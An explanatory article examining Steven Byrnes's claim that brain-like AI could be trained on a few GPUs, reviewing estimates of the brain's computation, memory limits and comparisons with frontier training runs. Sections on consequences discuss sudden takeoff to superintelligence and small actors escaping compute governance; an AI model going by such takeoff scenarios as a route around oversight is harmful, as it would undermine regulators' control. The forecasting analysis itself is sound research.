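# Compute efficiency of brain-like learning and its consequences for AI takeoff and governance

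## What is the claim about brain-like learning and compute?

Brain-like learning means learning by the principles the human brain uses, in software that need not copy the brain neuron by neuron. The leading AI developers instead train large language models (LLMs), which learn mainly by predicting text, in data centres full of specialised chips. A human brain appears to reach adult competence with far less computation than those training runs use, though nobody knows in detail how. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, infers that a general AI built on the brain's principles would need only a handful of chips to train. Most AI safety researchers do not expect general AI to arrive by this route. If it did, AI could advance very abruptly, and governments could no longer control it by monitoring large data centres.

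### Operations, training and efficiency

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers write large totals with an exponent, so 1e14 means a 1 followed by 14 zeros. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude. An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy, Cotra (2020) estimates that a simple network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time it processes an input. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it uses about 3.5e11 FLOP on each token (a word or piece of a word).

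FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. The RTX 4090, a graphics card (GPU) that Nvidia sells for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s. If memory didn't limit it, it could do the arithmetic for one GPT-3 token in about four thousandths of a second.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a system from its starting state, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it afterwards. OpenAI used about 1e23 FLOP to train GPT-3, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog essay that looks back on Cotra's report. With the same amount of compute, the finished model could produce several hundred billion tokens. Brains have a much lower ratio of training compute to inference compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) points out that turning a newborn into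 a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had put the same ratio for AI at perhaps several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference, except that the algorithms are different.

Compute efficiency is how much capability a learning method yields per FLOP of training, and data efficiency is how much it yields per unit of experience. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts into about 100 human lifetimes at reading speed. A person who writes well after a single lifetime is therefore more data-efficient than GPT-3, but not necessarily more compute-efficient, because a learner can get more out of each sentence by spending more operations on it.

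Energy efficiency is capability per unit of electricity or food. The brain runs on 20 watts, but how many FLOP it uses and how much data it needs can't be inferred from that figure. In the discussion below his 2023 essay, Byrnes imagined a chip that needs 1,000 times the brain's energy for the same calculation. It would draw 20 kilowatts and cost about $2 an hour to power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than his local minimum wage. The chip would still perform the same number of operations as the brain and learn from the same amount of experience.

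### What Byrnes estimates

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes guesses that "something like one consumer gaming GPU" will be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022, or about 2e22 FLOP. His baseline is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2e25 FLOP.

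The two figures are roughly consistent. At 8.3e13 FLOP/s, an RTX 4090 would need about seven and a half years to perform 2e22 FLOP. One commenter on the 2023 essay said the card could reach up to 1e15 FLOP/s on dense matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic it does fastest, and at that speed the job would take under eight months. Byrnes accepts that a researcher with one card might wait "many months", but he expects people to use something more like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, which each perform roughly 1e15 FLOP/s. Ten of those would finish in a little over three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he predicts.

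His example of human-level AI is one that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, which requires much more than doing well on tests. He thinks LLMs will never manage this, and that the AI that does will belong to a different family of algorithms.

Byrnes calls his numbers guesses, and they rest largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He does not defend them in the 2025 essay but refers readers to his 2023 essay. There he gave a 75% chance that a January 2023 gaming PC could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once developers had spent about three years improving a known method. He gave an 85% chance that a 2033 PC could do so at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both probabilities concern inference. Byrnes discussed training in a short side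 note at the end, based on the 20-to-1 ratio, so he gave less written argument for the training half of the 2025 claim, which is the more surprising half.

Byrnes acknowledges that few people agree with him. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field. This figure is his impression rather than a survey result, but nobody disputes that he is in the minority.

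### The argument, premise by premise

Byrnes does not set out his case as a formal proof. Taken apart, it needs four premises:

1. The brain's computation is modest.
2. A person learns what they know within one lifetime.
3. Engineers can implement the brain's learning principles on chips at a similar operation count.
4. Somebody will find those principles.

Byrnes treats 1e14 FLOP/s, about the speed of an RTX 4090, as a generous upper limit on the brain's computation. When he wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3e17 FLOP/s for an AI on a par with humans, 3,000 times his figure.

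Multiplying the brain's modest rate of computation by the number of seconds in an upbringing gives a modest total, but that total measures the compute needed for training only if the learning happens during the upbringing. Byrnes thinks it does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his model of the brain as two interacting systems, a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem that acquires its knowledge during the animal's life. He regards the whole cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For readers who reject that, Byrnes also argues that the design of the entire brain has to fit into a rather small genome. That design has changed little since our ancestors split from the chimpanzees', yet it went on to produce farming, computers and rockets, which were no help to anyone on the savannah.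 Cotra counters that babies may be born with considerable knowledge, such as an intuitive grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. If much of the learning happened during evolution, counting only one lifetime underestimates the compute required.

Whether the principles would run as efficiently on silicon is a separate question. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which is slower by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks high estimates of the compute AI needs often measure what it would take to simulate the brain in this way, rather than to run its algorithms directly. He later gave the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to make a perfect software copy of it run on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand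 times faster, though less exact copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

A commenter on the essay objected to this step in particular. Connections in the brain are sparse, and few of them carry a signal at any moment. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic, where zeros take as much computation as any other number. The commenter estimated that running a brain-sized model on such hardware would take about 1e17 FLOP/s, and that fetching the model's contents from memory would alone take about 100 RTX 4090s. Byrnes had argued that the chip would have much less to fetch, because an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of information in its 100 trillion synapses. In 2024 he raised that to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people who memorise thousands of books. The essay also cites another critic, Jacob Cannell, who thinks training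 would take around 1,000 GPUs, again because of memory. These objections would refute the claim about a single gaming PC. They would weaken the broader idea less, since a university or a small company can rent 1,000 GPUs.

The remaining issue is discovery, where current neuroscience does not support Byrnes. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on them are toy models. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* distinguishes understanding the brain from understanding it well enough to build something similar, which he considers dramatically easier. He compares the latter to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which many programmers can do without being able to explain what the network has learned.

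An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, and notes that a $1 million prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Cotra made the economic version of the objection in 2020, arguing that many companies could already afford training runs on the scale of a human lifetime, but none had produced a transformative system. Her point counts heavily against the idea that the methods of 2020 were good enough and only needed money, but much less against Byrnes's claim, which is about a method no one has thought of yet.

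### What would follow

Four consequences recur in discussions of the claim, and they do not all stand or fall together.

The most direct consequence is a compute overhang, meaning that a new algorithm could immediately use chips already in place. This depends on the brain's computation being modest and on its principles working on silicon with a similar amount of compute. The compute needed for training matters little, because chip owners can copy a finished system however much the first one took to train. Some people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, have argued that building general AI sooner is safer because the overhang will be smaller, but Byrnes replies that the chips are already there.

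A sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid passage from AI that matters little to AI far beyond human ability, depends mostly on a strong form of the premise about discovery. The missing principles have to be few, and researchers have to discover them late and close together. Training that needs little compute then speeds up the takeoff, since a team can repeat its experiments in weeks. Byrnes estimates that the whole passage would take two years or less. A sceptical commenter on his 2025 essay grants that training will eventually need little compute, but still expects a gradual approach. The commenter expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research, using a far bigger cluster and a cruder version of the same method, more than a year before anyone trains a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

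Proliferation means that small actors gain the ability to build such systems. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors would probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. This consequence depends on the premise of learning within a lifetime. Without it, small actors could afford to run a system but not to train one, and a few rich organisations would keep control of training. In 2023, however, Byrnes doubted that this distinction between running and training would hold for long. He thought the parameters of a trained system would leak sooner or later, and adapting a leaked system costs far less than training a new one.

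Proliferation would weaken compute governance. Regulators who work through chips and training compute need dangerous projects to be large enough to notice, and Byrnes describes ten H100s as "all-but-impossible to track or govern". How much governance would weaken depends on how many chips brain-like training needs. If it needed tens of thousands, regulators could still monitor such projects.

### Earlier versions of the idea

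Forecasters were comparing computers with brains decades before LLMs. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both based forecasts on when affordable machines would match the brain's processing power, a threshold known as hardware parity. Moravec's forecasts were too early. *Bio Anchors*, a 2022 essay, reports an explanation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that Moravec had ignored the training phase. Hardware parity concerns only inference, and a computer as fast as a brain must also be trained.

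The closest precursor to Byrnes's scenario is Yudkowsky's, in which a small team with very little hardware builds a system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months. The researcher Paul Christiano has called the small-group part "improbable and crazy". Byrnes keeps the small team and the small computer but does not think the jump to superintelligence requires self-improvement. Yudkowsky's hardware estimates are also lower than Byrnes's. He suggested that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent thought onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human engineers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes could find no written justification for either figure and suspects that the 286's 16 megabytes of memory would be too little.

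The best-known version of the calculation behind the training claim is the "lifetime anchor" in Cotra's report. She multiplied the brain's estimated FLOP/s by the seconds from birth to peak productivity and got about 1e24 FLOP. She then raised her median estimate for AI a thousandfold, the opposite direction from Byrnes. She reasoned that AI models already needed far more data than a person does, and that human artefacts tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Cotra was "quite skeptical" that the lifetime was the right yardstick and gave it only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast. Byrnes took up the anchor the following year in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021).

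Yudkowsky objected to the whole method because he thought a new paradigm would make calculations based on existing techniques irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judged that no such shift had occurred as of March 2026, and that AI had improved since 2020 through larger data centres and through algorithmic gains that researchers could measure as multiples of compute. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that he still expected a new paradigm, "probably" in 5 to 25 years.

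## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Byrnes reached his figure of 1e14 FLOP/s by revising an earlier and much longer investigation, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods of estimation. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so he asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to estimate how many a new one needs. That many bricks would be enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

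### Counting the signals between neurons

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other neurons, and at each one it can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" assigns some arithmetic to each of these events. It assumes that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

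The brain has about 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. If a spike reaches each synapse somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arrive at synapses every second across the whole brain. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of them:

(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

Many earlier estimates used 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate mainly because of the brain's limited energy supply. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Direct recordings tend to show higher rates, but they probably favour active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that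 recordings may miss them.

The computation per spike is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount (the strength of the synapse) to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar assumed in 2010 that reproducing this takes at least 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for possible omissions.

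A model must also work out when each neuron fires. A common simplified model, called integrate-and-fire, needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, needs about 1.2 million. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1 million FLOP/s per neuron in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a shorter summary of the investigation. For 1e11 neurons, that comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses, so modeling firing might take as much computation as modeling the synapses without changing the overall range much.

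He assumes learning fits into the same budget, though he is unsure. He also assumes that the brain's other signals, such as slowly spreading chemicals, add little, because most are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

Nobody knows how much biological detail matters, and this method's estimates depend heavily on how much is included. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates run from 1e15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 1e43 for a simulation of individual molecules. Even a model that goes no deeper than synapses requires 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second if it updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues used a seven-layer artificial network to imitate a single cortical neuron, and a brain made of such networks might need 1e21 FLOP/s. But the neuron they imitated was itself a detailed computer model receiving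 random inputs, and a network that copies it to the millisecond may do far more arithmetic than the neuron's function requires.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job software can already do, at least roughly. One candidate is the retina, the layer of neural tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 1e9 calculations per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times bigger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. According to the Open Philanthropy summary, this implies that the brain performs 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second.

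However, the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different lighting. Artificial networks that predict the retina's actual output appear to need about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times his figure. That would imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain. Because the two estimates for the retina are so far apart, they don't narrow the range for the brain by much.

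The other candidate is the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, uses about 1e9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that 0.003% to 1% of the brain does comparable work, and that the network would need 10 to 1,000 times as much computation to recognise images as well as a person. Together, these guesses give 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and treats the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

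### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3e-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7e21 erasures per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most about 7e21 FLOP/s, or 1e21 if it worked with 8-bit numbers. With the multiplier circuits engineers use today, the maximum falls to 1e19 FLOP/s.

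This limits what a computer could do on 20 watts, but matching the brain could take more computation than that. In theory, a system can perform very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, and software might need many FLOP to reproduce them. Carlsmith still thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that it is far lower.

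Some people use the principle to argue for a high estimate. Anthony Aguirre said in the Metaculus discussion that he would be surprised if evolution had not come within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that a typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Divided among a typical neuron's 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, that is still at least a million times the minimum for each. Much of the energy is used to carry the spike along a fibre, which moves a bit from one place to another without computing anything. Byrnes's argument is stronger. The limit is useful as an upper bound, but the brain's energy use gives no reason to think it operates near that bound.

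The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. A processor sits idle if its data arrives too slowly, so a system's communication capacity gives some indication of how much computing it can usefully do. AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group, measured this capacity in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputing measure of how fast a machine follows links through a random network. It counted each spike through a synapse as one link and put the brain at 2e13 to 6e14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and the same ratio would give the brain 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

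Christiano used the same general idea and got a far lower number. He loosely estimated the brain's communication capacity and judged it comparable or inferior to that of a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, which suggests that 1e14 FLOP/s or less may be enough. Carlsmith checked neither estimate. The AI Impacts estimate assumes that brains have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as supercomputers. That is doubtful, because modern chips do an unusually large amount of arithmetic relative to the data they move, so the estimate is probably too high.

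### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the probability that more than 1e21 is required below 10%. He finds the arguments for going below his mechanistic range more persuasive than those for going above it. For instance, many neurons may do redundant work, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

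Carlsmith's academic background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts he interviewed were not a representative sample and may lean towards low estimates. The underlying science is also limited. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. His estimates also assume a computer with enough memory, and software that may be very hard to create.

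His conclusion only partly supports Byrnes's figure. It leaves a substantial chance, perhaps just under a half, that 1e15 FLOP/s is too little, and Byrnes's figure is a tenth of that.

### Byrnes's lower figure

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and lowers each of its inputs. He prefers 1e14 synapses to 1e15. He traces the higher number to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded several numbers up and gave every neuron as many synapses as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. AI Impacts estimates 1.8e14 to 3.2e14, so Byrnes is probably right to reject 1e15, though his number may be too low by a factor of two or three.

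Byrnes also thinks 0.1 spikes per second is a better guess than 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and contribute little to an average over synapses. Lennie's energy calculation supports him, giving a rate of 0.16 spikes per second. At that rate, the brain's 2e14 synapses would receive about 3e13 spikes per second in total, which is within Byrnes's range of 1e13 to 1e14.

Counting only one FLOP per spike is more debatable. Byrnes cites a model in which the branches of a cortical neuron perform simple logic. Several neighbouring synapses must be active together to have an effect, and any one such group is enough. A computer could do this with much less than one FLOP per spike, but Byrnes strongly suspects that synapses also do other things.

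His sum also leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. The integrate-and-fire model, applied to 1e11 neurons, takes 5e14 to 1.3e15 FLOP/s, which is five to thirteen times his total. Byrnes partly addresses this. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for how slowly signals travel in the body, a problem computers do not have. The cortex has only about 20 billion neurons, and for those alone the same model takes 1e14 to 2.6e14 FLOP/s.

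Learning could be a bigger omission. David Dalrymple, one of the people Carlsmith consulted, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per second for every synapse, or 1e17 for the brain. He thinks learning depends on around ten interacting quantities in each small compartment of a neuron, all changing about a hundred times a second, and says his estimate would be much lower for a brain that only had to use what it already knew. Byrnes also has to count learning, since he believes that a real general AI must keep learning while it works, but he guesses that it involves fewer than 1% of the spikes that reach synapses. Their estimates differ by a factor of about 1,000, and neither has an experiment that would settle the question.

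The last step is to estimate how much less computation it takes to run the brain's algorithm directly than to simulate the cells that run it. Byrnes's examples, the pocket calculator and the Super Nintendo, show how large the difference can be. A more extreme example is a program that simulates very old arcade games transistor by transistor. In 2011, the fastest PC available could not run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed this way. For the brain, Byrnes guesses that running the algorithm directly takes about 100 times less computation, and admits that he gives no justification for the number.

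His 1e14 does not depend on that guess, because the trimmed inputs already give 1e13 to 1e14. He treats the factor of 100 as a safety margin, which is why he calls 1e14 "a very conservative upper bound". If Dalrymple were right about learning and Byrnes about the saving, the estimate would be 1e15.

A weakness of these examples is that the people who wrote the fast emulators knew what the console was computing. Nobody knows what the brain is computing, and the usual methods of neuroscience may not reveal it. In 2017 Jonas and Kording tried those methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting structure in the data but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information. Rosa Cao, another of Carlsmith's interviewees, adds that the brain uses chemical reactions that require nothing extra from it but take a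 lot of compute to simulate. If those reactions are important to how the brain works, a programmer needs to find a substitute that takes little compute before an emulation can save any.

Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that researchers will miss a principle that makes the brain computationally efficient and compensate with brute force. He thinks this is the most likely way for his estimate of 1e14 to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The estimate is reasonable for everyday signalling in an adult cortex, but it is too low to serve as an upper bound while the amount of computation needed for learning remains so uncertain.

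### Memory

Cannell, the critic who thinks training would take about 1,000 GPUs, largely accepts the estimated number of operations. He puts the brain at 1e14 to 1e15 multiplications and additions per second, which is within reach of a single GPU. His objection concerns memory bandwidth. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes him as saying that a 2022 GPU could perform up to 1e15 simple operations per second but fetch only about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory. To run at full speed, it has to use each byte about a thousand times.

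In dense matrix arithmetic, a GPU can apply each number it fetches from memory to many inputs at once. If it ran a single artificial brain, it would have to fetch a value for each synapse and use it only once. A biological brain avoids this fetching because each synapse both stores a value and does the calculation with it. Storing a hundred trillion synapses at one byte each would also take 100 terabytes, over a thousand times the memory of a data-centre GPU when Cannell was writing.

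Spreading the synapses over 1,000 GPUs solves the storage problem, and the same machines could then run about 1,000 copies of the brain in parallel, because every value they fetched would serve all the copies. On Cannell's figures the cost is still about one GPU per mind, but nobody can buy fewer than a thousand. (He also thinks the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, and expects a slower takeoff for that reason.)

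Dense matrices also add computation for connections that don't exist. The commenter who estimated 1e17 FLOP/s reasoned that at least nine in ten possible connections between nearby neurons are missing. A dense matrix holding 1e14 synapses would then have 1e15 entries, most of them zero, and a GPU updating them all 100 times a second would perform 1e17 operations per second. Like Cannell's 100 terabytes, this estimate assumes that the software copies the brain's wiring synapse by synapse.

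Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge an LLM has, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex would hold about 10. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes.

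This works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse, whereas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits, or about 60 terabytes across 1e14 synapses. The second figure measures capacity, which a synapse may not fully use. Byrnes also suggests that a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For example, the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges separately in each of hundreds of thousands of small patches, while a computer could store the method once.

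Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks those books would take about 3 gigabytes as efficiently compressed text. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have remembered what the pages looked like.

Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusions, but it matters for a single gaming PC. An RTX 4090 could read through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, but 100 gigabytes only ten times a second. The 100 gigabytes also would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so the PC would have to keep most of the knowledge in slower storage and fetch what it needed. Byrnes thinks human memory already works somewhat like this. People often fail to recall something until a friend jogs their memory, so most of what they know must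 be inactive at any moment.

His second correction, made at the same time, was that a system that is still learning may need to track a vast number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all false, in case evidence for one builds up. Engineers can often compress a network heavily after training, but training a small one from the start gives worse results. How much an adult knows may therefore be a poor guide to the memory that learning requires, which makes Cannell's objection more serious for training than for running a finished system.

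Cannell replied that a computer must do more work to use information that is stored compactly. Byrnes doubts this, because it would mean that the brain, which stores information less compactly, gets much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He calculates that a tenth of the cortex performs 3e12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time it takes to think a thought, and that GPT-3 needs only 3e11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. By Cotra's count, GPT-3 uses 3.5e11 FLOP just to process the token and about another 7e11 to learn from it, which cuts its advantage from tenfold to about threefold. The comparison also treats one token from a 2020 model as equal to one human thought, and it is too loose to rule out Cannell's objection.

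So Byrnes's operation count is better supported than his claim that everything fits on one graphics card. The table below covers only operations, and any shortage of memory would raise the number of chips needed.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic method | 1e13 to 1e17 | Nobody knows how much biological detail matters |
| Retina, Moravec's version | 1e12 to 1e15 | The retina does more than detect edges and motion |
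| Retina, artificial networks | 1e16 to 1e20 | The networks may do more arithmetic than the task needs |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 | Two of the main inputs are guesses |
| Landauer limit | At most 1e19 to 7e21 | The brain's operations need not resemble FLOP |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 1e16 to 3e17 | Brains may not share the balance of a supercomputer |
| Communication, Christiano | 1e14 or less | Loose estimate that nobody has checked in detail |
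| Byrnes's revision | 1e14 or less | Assumes that learning costs very little |
| Dalrymple, including learning | About 1e17 | Assumes that software must track each synapse's chemistry |
| Dense copy of the brain's wiring | About 1e17 | Spends most of its operations on connections that do not exist |

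## How does a human upbringing compare with a frontier training run?

The brain's lifetime compute, the total from birth to adult competence, is its FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds in twenty years, about 6.3e8. This counts sleep and assumes the same rate at every age, but those simplifications matter far less than the choice of rate. The table below covers four rates: the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, Byrnes's upper limit, the rate Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not to be enough, and Dalrymple's estimate, which allows for learning.

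The last two columns show how many upbringings would equal one large training run. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, one of the largest estimates published for any model.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Compute over 20 years (FLOP) | Upbringings per GPT-4 | Upbringings per Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6.3e21 | 3,200 | 79,000 |
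| 1e14 | 6.3e22 | 320 | 7,900 |
| 1e15 | 6.3e23 | 32 | 790 |
| 1e17 | 6.3e25 | 0.3 | 8 |

Training Grok 4 took between about 8 and about 80,000 times the computation of a human upbringing, depending entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing rate. Using GPT-4 instead of Grok 4 divides the ratio by 25, and ending the upbringing at age 30 instead of 20 divides it by 1.5. If Dalrymple is right, training GPT-4 took a third of the computation of an upbringing. A frontier model takes thousands of times more compute than a person only if the brain runs at about 1e14 FLOP/s or lower.

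The ratio also rises whenever a developer uses more compute, whether or not the extra was necessary. GPT-3's training took about 3e23 FLOP, based on Cotra's count of roughly 1e12 FLOP for each of its 300 billion tokens. (Astral Codex Ten's 1e23 is an order-of-magnitude figure.) At Byrnes's rate, 3e23 FLOP is only five upbringings.

In the discussion below *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell compared GPT-3 with just the language areas of the cortex. He estimated that those areas use about 1e13 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, or 1e22 FLOP, which is a thirtieth of GPT-3's total. He called the two totals "fairly close". Byrnes doubts that the language areas and an LLM compute the same thing, but the comparison at least excludes the compute the brain uses for vision and movement, which GPT-3 never learned.

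Cotra's lifetime anchor is the same calculation with a higher rate and a later end point. She used 1e15 FLOP/s and, according to Epoch AI, counted from birth to age 32, or about 1e9 seconds. That gives 1e24 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Cotra then adjusted her figure upward, to a median of about 1e28 FLOP for AI, which is some 20 times Grok 4's total. The practical gap is smaller because she was estimating what 2020 methods would need, and better methods achieve more per FLOP. Her separate estimate of the computation done by evolution is many orders of magnitude larger.

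In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell estimates that a 30-year upbringing takes 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. He predicted that general AI would need about as much training compute as GPT-4, which is at least twice the top of that range. But he thinks the comparison should also include data movement, because a learner must fetch the values it operates on. He estimates that the brain moves 1e23 to 1e25 bytes during the upbringing. A GPU performs 100 to 1,000 operations for each byte it fetches, so GPT-4's training would have moved 2e22 to 2e23 bytes. Measured in bytes moved, an upbringing is between 0.5 and 500 times the size of GPT-4's training.

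That reverses the usual picture, but it is weak evidence about efficiency. A GPU fetches less because it uses each number many times, and reused numbers may contribute as much to learning as newly fetched ones. Cannell's count is more informative about hardware, where it bears on his memory-bandwidth objection.

### Checking Byrnes's figures

Byrnes's training figure of 2e22 FLOP is about a third of the 6.3e22 FLOP implied by his upper limit for the brain. The lower figure corresponds to a brain averaging about 3e13 FLOP/s, well within his range of 1e13 to 1e14. His training times are harder to reconcile with these figures.

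A chip that computes as fast as a brain would need the length of a human upbringing to do the same amount of computation. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, close to Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, so it would need 24 years to match a full upbringing at that limit. Even the smaller total of 2e22 FLOP would take it more than seven years, but Byrnes says "many months" in *Foom & Doom 1*.

Lower precision can make up much of the difference. The card multiplies large matrices faster when the numbers are stored in fewer bits, and the 1e15 FLOP/s that a commenter quoted is near its maximum. The H100's figure of 1e15 is for 16-bit numbers, so comparing it with 8.3e13 understates the gaming card's relative speed. No chip sustains its peak speed through a real training run, so the last row of the table assumes 40% of peak, which is fairly typical for large language models.

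| Hardware | Time for 2e22 FLOP | Time for 6.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 at 8.3e13 FLOP/s | 7.6 years | 24 years |
| One RTX 4090 at 1e15 FLOP/s | 8 months | 2 years |
| Ten H100s at full speed | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Ten H100s at 40% of full speed | 8 weeks | 6 months |

"Many months" on one card is possible, but only with low-precision matrix arithmetic. The run would take eight months at peak speed and 19 months at 40% of peak. Brain-like learning may be poorly suited to such arithmetic because the brain's connections are so sparse.

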